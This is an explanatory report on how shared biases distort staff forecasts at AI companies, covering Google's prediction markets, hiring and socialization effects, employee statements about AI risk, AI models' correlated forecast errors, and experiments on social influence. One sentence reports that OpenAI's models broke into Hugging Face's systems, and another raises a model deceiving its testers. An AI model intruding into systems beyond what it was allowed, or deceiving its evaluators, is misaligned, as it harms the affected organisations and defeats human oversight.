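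New employees bet more optimistically than colleagues who had been at Google longer. In a 2013 draft of their later paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that most new hires came straight from a degree program, and suggest that these hires may not yet have understood how far deadlines and demand targets were goals rather than predictions. Google advised teams to set targets they would meet only 65 percent of the time. This suggests that people arrived optimistic and became more realistic with experience, although another company could attract or train its staff differently.

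The same draft reports that people working on a project and their friends made about 10 percent of the trades and leaned toward optimism. The wider group of experienced engineers at headquarters leaned less and earned more. A company with enough past forecasts should therefore estimate the lean separately for the people who built what is being forecast.

The lean fell from 21 points in 2005 to 3 in 2006, then was 9 in 2007, though the last two figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Experienced traders tended to bet against the optimism, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that people who had done well were more likely to keep trading than those who had done badly. A staff survey might not improve in the same way. Respondents could learn from their scores, but poor forecasters would not lose influence if the survey gave everyone equal weight.

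### Neighboring desks

Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz also measured how strongly sitting near a colleague predicted a similar bet. For each trade, they worked out which contracts the other traders already held and checked whether the buyer's neighbors were more likely than the seller's to have bet the same way as the buyer. A trader was 12 to 20 percent more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague sitting 10 feet away had already done so.

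The effect weakened with distance. A five-foot wall between two desks made no difference, but employees on different floors of the same building bet no more alike than employees in different cities. Friendships did not predict similar bets well, although professional relationships that employees reported in a company survey did to some extent.

Neighbors might bet alike because they influence each other or because the company seats like-minded people together. Google's American employees changed offices about every 90 days, which let the researchers separate these explanations. If like-minded people were being seated together, a trader's bets should already resemble those of the people who would become neighbors three months later, whereas influence should produce a resemblance only after they have sat together.

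The results mostly support influence. Traders bet like the people who had sat near them three months earlier, and like those who currently shared their office. For future neighbors, the estimated effect of desk distance was only a fifth to a third as large as for past ones, and it could not be distinguished from zero. That estimate is uncertain enough that some of the similarity could still come from like-minded people ending up near each other.

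Neighbors who bet alike may share a mistake, but one may instead have told the other something true, which would make both more accurate. The researchers also warn that many of the markets covered subjects outside the traders' main jobs, which people might discuss only with whoever sits nearby. On a subject central to everyone's work, such as the safety of a new model, employees could hear the same arguments wherever they sit.

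### What survived in the later paper

Cowgill and Zitzewitz published a paper in 2015 that compares Google with Ford and a company they call Firm X. It includes the price analysis from the 2008 draft but not the part about desks, which appeared in the proceedings of a 2009 conference. The 2013 draft of the 2015 paper repeats most of the Google findings, with slightly different numbers.

| Finding at Google | Cowgill and colleagues, 2008 draft | Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013 draft |
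|---|---|---|
| Overall optimism | 10.5 points | 10.3 points |
| Project deadlines | 21 points, together with product quality | 24 points |
| Product quality | Not separate | 9 points, not clearly above zero |
| Demand for products | 4 points, not clearly above zero | 4 points, not clearly above zero |
| Outside news | 10 points too pessimistic | 11 points too pessimistic |
| Extra optimism after a 2 percent share-price rise | 4.4 points | 3 to 4 points |
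| New hires more optimistic | Yes | Yes |
| Change over the period | Shrank | Essentially gone by the end |

The published paper keeps the main result. According to its abstract, the optimism at Google was the most notable inefficiency in the markets. The inefficiencies disappeared by the end of the period, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Schwarz says in a footnote to his history that he later replicated the optimism and desk-distance results in Google's second market, but he gives no figures.

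The 2013 draft reported an optimistic bias at both Ford and Google, but the published abstract mentions only Google. The Ford result came from markets where employees traded on which new car features would appeal to focus groups. Employees overestimated the features' appeal, and features with mixed support among staff seem never to have reached the required level of interest. But traders in these markets always expressed optimism by buying, so the researchers could not tell optimism from a general preference for buying. A survey organizer can avoid this problem by wording some questions so that "yes" is good news and others so that it is bad news, then converting the answers to a common scale.

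Firm X (Koch Industries in the 2013 draft) had almost no lean. Its 57 traders were hand-picked, made more than 200 trades each on average, and bet almost entirely on outside events such as commodity prices and unemployment. There was enough data to rule out an optimistic lean as large as Google's. The result shows that a company's staff need not be optimistic about everything. But these traders differed from Google's in what they bet on, their experience and how the company chose them, and the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

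### Whether the markets still beat the experts

A biased forecast can still be the best one available. At Ford, the employees' prediction market forecast weekly vehicle sales with a 25 percent lower mean squared error than the specialist who issued the official forecasts, so its typical miss was about 14 percent smaller. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten (p = 0.104). That falls short of the usual standard of one in twenty, and the comparison covered only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, so the evidence is suggestive rather than firm.

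The evidence from the other companies is statistically stronger. Google's markets had a 27 percent lower mean squared error than forecasts derived from the ranges that product managers helped set, and Firm X's markets beat similar in-house forecasts by 8 to 9 percent. But those managers may have put less effort into choosing ranges for a market than Ford's specialist put into an official forecast.

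All of these comparisons covered subjects where the lean was small or absent. The Google comparison covered demand for its products, not project deadlines, and the others covered vehicle sales and economic figures. They do not show that a market of employees beats experts when the employees are judging their own work. The experts also belonged to the same companies or worked with them, so beating them is weak evidence of how staff would compare with outsiders.

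### Anonymous traders

Fear of openly disagreeing with colleagues probably explains little of the optimism at Google. The traders were "anonymous to each other", according to ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*, although the researchers could see details about them, including where they sat. Bloomberg (2008) also described the bets in such company markets as anonymous.

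Traders were only partly anonymous, because Google published rankings of the most successful ones and held records linking each account to an employee. Even a trader who couldn't be identified might have had a motive to bet optimistically. Google displayed the prices on its intranet home page, so employees on a late project could make it look healthier by buying contracts on its success. Cowgill and Zitzewitz consider this possible, but the daily swings in optimism with the share price and the optimism of new hires suggest that much of the lean was sincere.

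### Forecasts of events that leave no record

A company cannot measure its staff's lean on catastrophes, because it has no set of past cases, some catastrophic and some not, against which to score their forecasts. Even for dangers that occur occasionally, it would need a very long record. Suppose employees put a 1 percent chance on each of many separate events that actually have a 3 percent chance. Although they understate the danger threefold, the company would need about 290 resolved questions for the difference to reach two standard errors.

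Ordinary records can also lack forecasts on important or sensitive subjects. Google chose not to run markets on the goals most relevant to its share price and left out projects too confidential for the whole staff to discuss. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other cases, each at a different company, in which senior managers had an internal market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project.

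The organizer therefore has to extrapolate from questions that do resolve. The Google results suggest choosing questions about the company's own work, such as whether outside testers will break a new safeguard within a week or whether a security fix will be ready on time. Questions about competitors or the economy resolve just as clearly, but the shared lean in forecasts on them may be quite different.

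Even after measuring a lean well, an organizer may not know how to correct a forecast of a rare event. In Google's two-answer markets, traders priced the bad outcome at 56 percent, but it happened 79 percent of the time. Suppose employees put the chance of a catastrophe at 3 percent. The organizer could add the same 23-point gap, which would raise the forecast to 26 percent, or assume that employees understate the odds by the same factor, about 2.9, which would raise it to only 8 percent. Both corrections fit the Google figures equally well, and no record of ordinary questions can show which, if either, applies to a catastrophe.

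## Identifying what staff of one AI company have in common

A company with no record of past forecasts can't measure the error its staff share, but it can ask which beliefs they probably have in common and where those beliefs came from, since the origin affects the remedy. If employees held a belief before they applied, the company can look for forecasters who never held it. If they picked it up at work, the company could learn something by asking new employees in their first week.

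### Attraction, hiring and departure

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model, which explains an organization's character by the kind of people in it. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, describe it as a cycle. It has three steps:

1. Attraction: people apply to organizations that seem to suit them.
2. Selection: the organization hires applicants who resemble its current members.
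3. Attrition: people who turn out not to fit leave.

The staff who remain are more alike than before, and they attract and choose the next recruits. Calling Schneider's second step "hiring" helps distinguish it from selection in the wider sense.

AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework* gives the example of a startup founded by engineers who like taking risks. Similar engineers apply, do well in interviews because they sound like the team, and stay. Cautious recruits feel out of place and leave within a year. As a result, when the company later needs careful people, it struggles to find them.

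An AI company's staff could come to share beliefs through the same cycle, without anyone changing their mind. If the founders expect AI to surpass humans within a few years, people who find that absurd will seldom apply, and the few who are hired may soon tire of the conversation and leave.

### How much colleagues resemble each other

Most tests of the model have measured personality. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations. The organization a manager worked for accounted for 24 percent of the variance in scores on a personality questionnaire, or 16 percent after allowing for differences between industries.

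*Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later European study, used the same questionnaire with 2,745 managers in 165 organizations and found a much smaller effect. Depending on the trait, the organization accounted for 0.3 to 4 percent of the variance. The two studies used different statistical methods, so the gap between their results does not show that European firms are more varied than American ones.

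In the European analysis, the share of variance due to the organization is roughly the correlation between two of its members. If forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.04, a company could get the equivalent of up to 25 independent forecasters by asking enough staff. With a correlation of 0.16, it could get only about 6. But 0.04 and 0.16 are correlations between personality scores, and two people with very different temperaments can make the same mistake about a model.

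In *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) pointed out that most earlier tests showed only that organizations differ from one another. Two firms can have different averages while each employs a wide variety of people. The European study therefore also compared the spread of scores within each organization with the spread that random answers would produce. Managers in the same organization were significantly more alike than chance would produce in only 10 to 39 percent of organizations, depending on the trait. With about 17 managers per organization, though, the test could easily have missed a modest resemblance.

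Oh and colleagues collected data at several points in time and tried to separate the effects of the three steps. Hiring did the most to make members of an organization alike, while attraction did the most to make organizations differ. Organizations came to differ most in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious. If the same happens among AI companies, their staffs could differ in how much they worry even when they see the same evidence.

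People also resemble others in their occupation. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people and found that those in the same organization or the same occupation had similar personalities. An AI company that adds a rival's engineers to its survey may therefore gain less variety than it expects.

These results concern personality, and sorting by belief could be stronger or weaker. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005) also examined values, which are somewhat closer to beliefs, among 467 employees and the chief executives of 32 organizations, and it too found that members of an organization resembled each other. Sorting by belief would be easier than sorting by temperament at an AI company, because applicants can read the company's views on risk before they apply, and interviewers can ask applicants about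 their own views.

### What newcomers learn

Socialization changes people after they join, and it can work together with hiring because people who already fit have less to adjust to. Chatman's *Matching People and Organizations* (1991) followed 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms. Auditors whose values matched those of their firm adjusted faster and were more satisfied.

Newcomers to an AI company also learn what their colleagues accept as evidence. If a new engineer worries that a model might be deceiving its testers, and colleagues often reply that it passed the deception test, the engineer may start to treat a passed test as settling the matter. At another company, newcomers might learn from their colleagues to take arguments about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seriously, but to regard fraud committed with today's models as a distraction.

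Staff of one company can share vocabulary that implies a forecast. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, told WIRED that colleagues there used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He described a consensus that the next year or two would be decisive for humanity. A newcomer who adopts such phrases can absorb an estimate of when the danger will come without examining it. However, this is one former employee's account, and the phrases do not show whether his colleagues learned the belief at Anthropic or already held it when they joined.

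### Telling selection from socialization

To separate the two, a company needs to know what people believed when it hired them. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, did this for personality, using German survey data from 2005 to 2017. They found that people with similar personalities joined similar occupations, those who fit badly were more likely to leave, and those who stayed in similar occupations became more alike. These findings apply to occupations, not individual firms.

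A company could use the same design to study beliefs. It could ask 100 recruits for the probability of a major AI accident in the next five years, then ask those still at the company again two years later. It could also ask outside researchers on both dates.

| Group | Average answer at hiring | Average answer two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | 20% | 18% |
| All 100 recruits | 14% | – |
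| The 20 who left | 22% | – |
| The 80 who stayed | 12% | 7% |

The employees who stayed end up 11 points below the outsiders. Six of those points were there at the start, when recruits answered 14 percent and outsiders 20 percent. Departures added 2 points, because the people who stayed had started at 12 percent, compared with 14 percent for all recruits. The last 3 points arose during employment, when the stayers' answers fell by 5 points and the outsiders' fell by 2.

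Asking rejected applicants as well would separate the effect of who applies from the effect of whom the company hires. If all applicants had averaged 15 percent, for example, the company's choice among them would explain only 1 of the 6 initial points.

A survey that only compares new and long-serving employees can't make these distinctions. New hires at Google were more optimistic, for instance, which could mean that employees became less optimistic with experience, that optimists left, or that the company had begun to hire more optimistic people.

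Asking staff for their estimates again when they leave helps explain why they go. If the 20 leavers had raised their estimates from 22 to 30 percent by their last day, something they saw at work might have alarmed them. If their estimates were still 22 percent, they more likely never fit in or left for reasons unrelated to risk.

### What AI company staff say they believe

Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees who left over concerns about safety, as Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* recounts. In Schneider's terms, their departure was attrition at OpenAI, and they would probably attract people with similar concerns to their new company.

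Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, in a thread that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces at length. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He also wrote that many at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while staff at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to get there first because they thought no one else would act responsibly.

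Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that staff believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it act as people intend). He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and did not endorse the charge of irresponsibility. In a second post, he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent.

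Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). If Marks is right, a survey's result could depend heavily on how many senior people it includes.

These remarks are informal impressions from people who chose to speak, so they can't establish how the beliefs of the two staffs differ. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. That count can't establish whether worried employees leave more often, because it doesn't include how many of them stayed or how many unworried colleagues left.

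Surveys of the wider field offer a rough comparison. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that humans would lose control of AI, the figure was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way this could happen, so its probability can't be higher than the total. The difference shows how much answers can vary with the wording or with who replies. Hubinger's figure is similar, but it refers to the next decade and to the death of all humans, so it doesn't show whether he is more worried than the typical researcher. Comparing employers would require asking staff at each company the same question at the same time.

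### More than 1,100 signatures

In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* warned of a real risk that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace progress deliberately. One version had 1,171 signatures, and Scripps News later reported nearly 1,400.

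The more than one thousand signers all endorsed the same text, which gave no probability, so their signatures are not independent forecasts. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the language. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive signed it. Some employees may have found it easier to sign because their leaders approved. The letter also appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so many signers were probably reacting to the same news.

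The signers did not all agree about the remedy either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments that several of them added. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. The signatures strongly suggest that many employees take the danger seriously, but reveal little about how likely they think it is. They also leave out everyone who read the letter and declined to sign.

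### Which forecasts each belief would distort

Staff at an AI company can share a prior that the technology is extremely dangerous and that the company should build it anyway because others would do it worse. Coxon described Anthropic this way. These two beliefs would distort different forecasts, sometimes in opposite directions.

The table lists beliefs that appear in the public statements or that Nolan attributes to the companies. For each belief, it gives the error to expect if staff hold it more strongly than the facts justify. If they hold it too weakly, the error reverses.

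| Shared belief | Question affected | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is very near | When will AI be able to automate AI research? | Date too early |
| Powerful AI could kill everyone | Will AI cause a global catastrophe within ten years? | Probability too high |
| Present models pose little risk | Will a current model cause serious harm this year? | Probability too low |
| Our company is more careful than others | Will our safeguards fail? | Probability too low |
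| Our company is more careful than others | Will a rival's safeguards fail? | Probability too high |
| Others will build it if we stop | Will the leading companies agree to slow down? | Probability too low |
| More capable AI will help make AI safe | Will researchers learn to control superintelligence in time? | Probability too high |

Errors in opposite directions can offset each other in a combined forecast. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a company's next model will be able to help with a major cyberattack, and a 20 percent chance that the safeguards would fail if it could. The chance of both is 8 percent. Staff who overestimate both the pace of AI and their own company's care might put these figures at 60 and 10 percent, which gives a combined forecast of 6 percent that looks nearly right. But if tests then show that the model has the ability, they will put the risk at 10 percent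 when it is really 20. An organizer can reduce this problem by asking about the ability and the safeguards separately.

Critics of a company can share some of its staff's beliefs. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, and Hubinger wrote something similar. Both may well be right, but a company that added Coxon to its panel as a dissenter would gain little diversity of opinion on that question.

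### Knowledge or culture

Employees of an AI company sometimes agree because they have seen results the public hasn't. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had become less confident that the risk from automated AI research was low, because it saw early signs of acceleration (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*). If employees raised their risk estimates when those signs appeared, they were responding to evidence. But Anthropic's founders were already worried when they left OpenAI, so their original concern can't have come from Anthropic's research, though it could have come from what they saw at OpenAI.

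Checking when employees formed or changed a belief is therefore one way to tell whether it reflects knowledge or culture. Beliefs they held before joining did not come from the company's unpublished results, but such a result may explain a belief that changed soon after it.

Staff of one company may also share access to confidential information. Marks's remark about senior staff is consistent with their knowing more, since they probably see more confidential work. But they may also have joined when the company attracted a different kind of person, or been promoted because they shared its outlook. A fairer comparison would match employees by seniority and year of hiring, then check whether those who had seen a certain result gave different forecasts from those who hadn't. Colleagues might still have told each other about the result, which would shrink the difference.

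The most direct test is to show outsiders the evidence in confidence. In the earlier example, 3 points of the gap between staff and outsiders arose at work. If the outsiders read the internal results and lowered their estimates from 18 to 15 percent, knowledge could account for all 3. If they stayed at 18, the difference could come from culture or from something the staff know that documents don't convey, such as how a model behaves over months of daily use. The outsiders could also have a prior that keeps them from giving the results enough weight.

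Comparing forecasts with outcomes can help decide between these explanations. If staff have better information, they should be more accurate than outsiders on questions where that information is relevant. If culture is responsible, they are likely to lean the same way on questions where they have no special information, and to be no more accurate than outsiders on those questions.

### Consulting the same AI model

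*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which Theodor Spiro published in May 2026, examines whether AI models share errors and pass them on to the people who consult them. It reports three studies using questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 after he removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

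Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the correlation includes the surprise that every forecaster shares on a yes-or-no question. His figures allow a rough correction. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.162 and an average covariance of 0.125. The Metaculus crowd's mean squared error on the same questions was 0.084. Even if all of that was unavoidable surprise, subtracting it from the variance and covariance leaves 0.078 and 0.041, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Three models would then provide about as much information as 1.5 independent forecasters, so asking several of them still adds little.

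In the second study, Spiro looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. Spiro took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the crowd's forecasts shortly before the release with those from February 2023 onward. The forecasts had moved toward the models' predictions, but also toward the truth, as one would expect when more news comes in. After allowing for that, Spiro found that the crowd had moved an extra 0.2 points toward the models for every 10 points between its earlier forecast and theirs. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points toward them, so the result is compatible with no influence.

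This is weak evidence that the errors do not spread. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The model forecasts also date from 2025, whereas people on Metaculus in early 2023 could consult only older models, which may have produced different answers.

In the third study, Spiro compared the crowd's average error in five subject areas with the models'. The correlation between the two was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterward. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. But with only five subject areas, the change could easily be due to chance.

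Even a firm finding that models did not influence Metaculus forecasters might not apply to AI company staff. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than the models, whose mean squared errors were at least 0.161, so its members had little reason to defer to the models. Employees forecasting the risks of their own systems may lack such a track record and may rely on their company's model every day.

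A company can test whether consulting its model makes staff forecasts more alike, much as Spiro proposes for forecasters in general. It could ask everyone for a first forecast without AI, then let a randomly chosen half consult the model before everyone gives a second. If that half's forecasts move closer together but become no more accurate on the questions that resolve, the model has made the staff agree more without improving their judgment.

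## Deciding when forecasters may see each other's answers

A company that surveys its staff has to decide whether they answer alone or after hearing from colleagues. Discussion lets an engineer who watched a safeguard fail tell the others, but it can also let one confident person pull everybody toward the same number. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which social influence made groups more accurate and others in which it made them less accurate. The results differ largely because of when people saw other answers and whose answers they saw.

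### The Zurich experiment

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known of these experiments. It involved 144 students at ETH Zurich, in 12 laboratory sessions of 12 students each. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders registered there in 2006. They gave five estimates in a row for each question and learned the true answer only after the fifth. An estimate within 10 percent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and estimates within 20 or 40 percent earned less, so copying others paid only if it brought a student closer to the truth.

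In each session, the students answered two of the questions without seeing any information about each other's answers. On two more, they saw the average of all twelve answers from the previous round. On the remaining two, they saw everyone's answers, as a list and as a chart of how each person's estimates had moved. Each session's answers to one question counted as a group, and the researchers varied which questions fell under which condition so that each condition covered 24 groups.

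Lorenz and colleagues describe three effects of seeing other people's answers. Answers within a group became much more alike, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly (the social influence effect). The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers (the range reduction effect). To measure this, they counted how many of a group's twelve estimates lay below the true value and how many lay above it, and took the smaller number. A score of 6 means the true value was in the middle of the estimates, and 0 means it was outside their range. Groups of students who saw other answers scored about one point lower than groups who saw none. The students who saw other answers also became more confident in their estimates, as rated on a six-point scale, although their groups were no more accurate (the confidence effect).

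In this experiment, the crowd's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, although the significance tests only partly support the decline. People nonetheless often cite the experiment as evidence that influence makes a crowd less accurate, and its title encourages that reading. The students also became more accurate individually. This follows from the diversity prediction theorem if diversity fell and the crowd's error did not rise, and a later reanalysis cited in Becker's (2018) thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, confirmed it.

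The groups' answers lost their diversity, so their agreement was no longer useful evidence of accuracy. Someone who saw only the fifth-round answers would find a dozen similar, confident estimates and could easily mistake them for a dozen independent ones. A safety team that receives a staff forecast after a long meeting could make the same mistake.

Becker also argues that Lorenz and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect a real improvement in the crowd's accuracy. He fitted a model of influence to earlier data and concluded that they had probably missed such an improvement. Their finding of no significant change is therefore weak evidence that influence doesn't affect accuracy.

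### Which average people see

The result also depends on how one defines the crowd's answer. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed far too high, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. These high guesses inflate the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. They have much less effect on the geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting back. The table shows both means for the students' first estimates on three of the questions.

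| Question | Truth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |
| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

The arithmetic mean came closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21 percent of cases, so by that measure there was no wisdom of the crowd for influence to undermine. The geometric mean came closer in 77 percent of cases, and Lorenz and colleagues used it to judge the groups. But they showed the students the arithmetic mean, because most people find it easier to understand.

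This mismatch helps explain why the crowd's error fell. The displayed average was usually far above most answers, so it drew students upward. The geometric mean of their first answers was a little below the truth on all six questions, so raising their answers brought it closer. On questions where students started too high, the same display could have increased the group's error.

Forecasts of rare dangers can be just as lopsided. Suppose five employees put the chance of a serious accident at 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 30 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 7 percent and the geometric mean about 1.2 percent. If the organizer displays the arithmetic mean, the four employees below it may raise their forecasts, whereas displaying the geometric mean may lead the two above it to lower theirs. The organizer's choice of summary can therefore change the second round of forecasts before anyone has offered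 a reason.

An extreme answer can also be a joke. Lorenz and colleagues removed four absurdly large estimates from their data, some of which students had entered to see how far the average would move.

### Equal influence and a central person

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) wrote the main reply to the Zurich experiment, *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online and randomly assigned them to groups of 40. Participants looked at pictures and estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a crowd who wore hats. Each gave one answer alone and then had two chances to revise it.

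In 13 groups, everyone saw the average answer of four others, so nobody had more connections than anyone else. In another 13, 39 people saw only the answer of one central person. People in eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The researchers measured errors in standard deviations of the first answers, which makes errors comparable across questions with very different scales.

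| Groups | Error of the group's average at first | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal connections | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central person pulling toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Central person pulling away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No information about others | 0.69 | 0.68 |

With equal connections, the error of the average fell in 12 of the 13 groups. The typical individual's error fell by 23 percent, and the spread of answers by 43 percent. These groups lost much of their diversity, as in Zurich, but also became more accurate. The control groups barely improved, so the gain did not come just from thinking again.

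In groups with a central person, the outcome depended on which side of the group's average that person's first answer fell. That answer pulled the group toward the truth in 30 cases and away from it in 27. Choosing a central person who had done well before would not have helped much, because accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another. The central people became more accurate because they saw the average of everyone else's answers. A manager who announces a forecast and then listens to the staff may therefore improve their own forecast but make the staff's worse.

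### Why accurate people can pull a group toward the truth

Becker and colleagues explain the gain with a model in which each person's new answer is a mixture of the old one and the average of the answers they saw:

new answer = α × own answer + (1 − α) × average of the others' answers

The self-weight α is 1 for someone who ignores everyone else and 0 for someone who adopts the others' average. Most participants' revisions fitted the model, and those participants' self-weight averaged 0.63 in the first revision.

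In an invented example, three employees forecast 18, 12 and 6 security incidents, and 20 occur. Their average forecast is 12. If each employee then sees the average of the other two forecasts and gives it a weight of 0.4, with 0.6 on their own, the forecasts become 14.4, 12 and 9.6. They are closer together, but their average is still 12. If the most accurate employee instead puts a weight of 0.8 on their own forecast and the least accurate puts 0.4 on theirs, the forecasts become 16.2, 12 and 11.4, and the average rises to 13.2. If those two weights are swapped, the average falls to 10.8.

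In the experiment, people with larger errors revised their answers more. Some of this was bound to happen, because inaccurate answers tend to be far from everyone else's and so have further to move. After adjusting for that distance, the correlation between error and size of revision was still 0.25. Groups in which this pattern was stronger improved more.

If each person's new answer lies between their old one and the others' average, no forecast in the example can rise above 18, the highest of the three initial forecasts. So if all the employees start too low, exchanging numbers can raise the group's forecasts only as far as its most accurate member's initial forecast. To go higher, the group would need a new fact or argument from a colleague.

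### When people talk instead of exchanging numbers

One person can become central in an open discussion even if nobody was assigned that role. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) tested this with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Half the groups talked in an online chat for three minutes. In the other half, members saw a list of one another's estimates and the average, and revised their own several times.

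The average became more accurate in 54 percent of the discussions and 45 percent of the numerical exchanges. Neither figure differs clearly from half, so the study did not reproduce the reliable gain from exchanging numbers that Becker and colleagues reported in 2017. Groups did tend to improve when their more accurate members revised less, and to get worse when those members revised more, which supports the mechanism.

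Discussion improved the average answer in 69 percent of groups where most members had started on the same side of the group's initial average as the truth, but in only 40 percent of groups where most had started on the other side. The researchers attribute this to some members gaining more influence than others. Discussion was significantly more likely to help when the person who sent the most messages had started on the correct side, yet talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. When one person dominates, that person is more likely to come from the majority, so discussion is more likely to help if the majority starts on the correct side.

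*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a reanalysis of four earlier datasets covering 2,885 people. It concludes that the structure of a network cannot explain the effect of influence unless the pattern of first estimates is also taken into account. An organizer can see that pattern before a discussion begins, but does not know whether the truth is above or below the average estimate.

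More recent work suggests that what people talk about also matters. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) had 500 people answer general-knowledge questions alone and then discuss some of them in online groups of four. The groups' agreed answers had an average normalized error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' first answers. Members contributed about equally, which may be easier to achieve in a group of four than in one of 20.

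Trained raters then judged how each group had reached its answer. Some groups mostly traded their first guesses. Others broke the problem into parts, for instance by estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower from the number of stories in a building of that size and the height of one story. Groups that relied more on breaking the problem down made smaller errors, although the correlation was only −0.20. A second study with 240 people gave stronger evidence, because the researchers told some groups to break problems down and others to combine their first guesses. The groups told to break problems down were more accurate.

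AI models show a similar pattern. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports an experiment in which models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar. Their estimates improved somewhat when they saw one another's numbers, and more when they deliberated.

For staff forecasts, these results support using small groups that discuss a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. But colleagues can share a mistaken belief about each part, and splitting the question will not correct it. The participants in these studies were not coworkers who shared the same training and a stake in the answer.

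### Answering one after another

In many meetings, people give their views in turn. This can cause an information cascade, in which people set aside their own evidence and copy those who spoke before them.

Suppose employees take turns saying whether they think a safeguard will hold, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer 60 percent of the time. The first person follows their own evidence, and so does the second, even when it conflicts with the first person's answer. If the first two agree, the third person knows of two pieces of evidence on one side and has at most one on the other, so it makes sense to agree with them whatever the third person's own evidence suggests. The third answer then reveals nothing new, so the fourth person and everyone after are in the same position. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the process starts again with the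 third person.

The first two forecasters are both right 36 percent of the time and both wrong 16 percent of the time, so a cascade is wrong in 16 cases out of 52, or 31 percent. The majority will be right only about 69 percent of the time, however many people the company asks. Fifteen independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time would reach a correct majority 79 percent of the time, and by the jury theorem a larger group would do better still. Yet copying is sensible for each person, because joining a cascade makes them right 69 percent of the time instead of 60.

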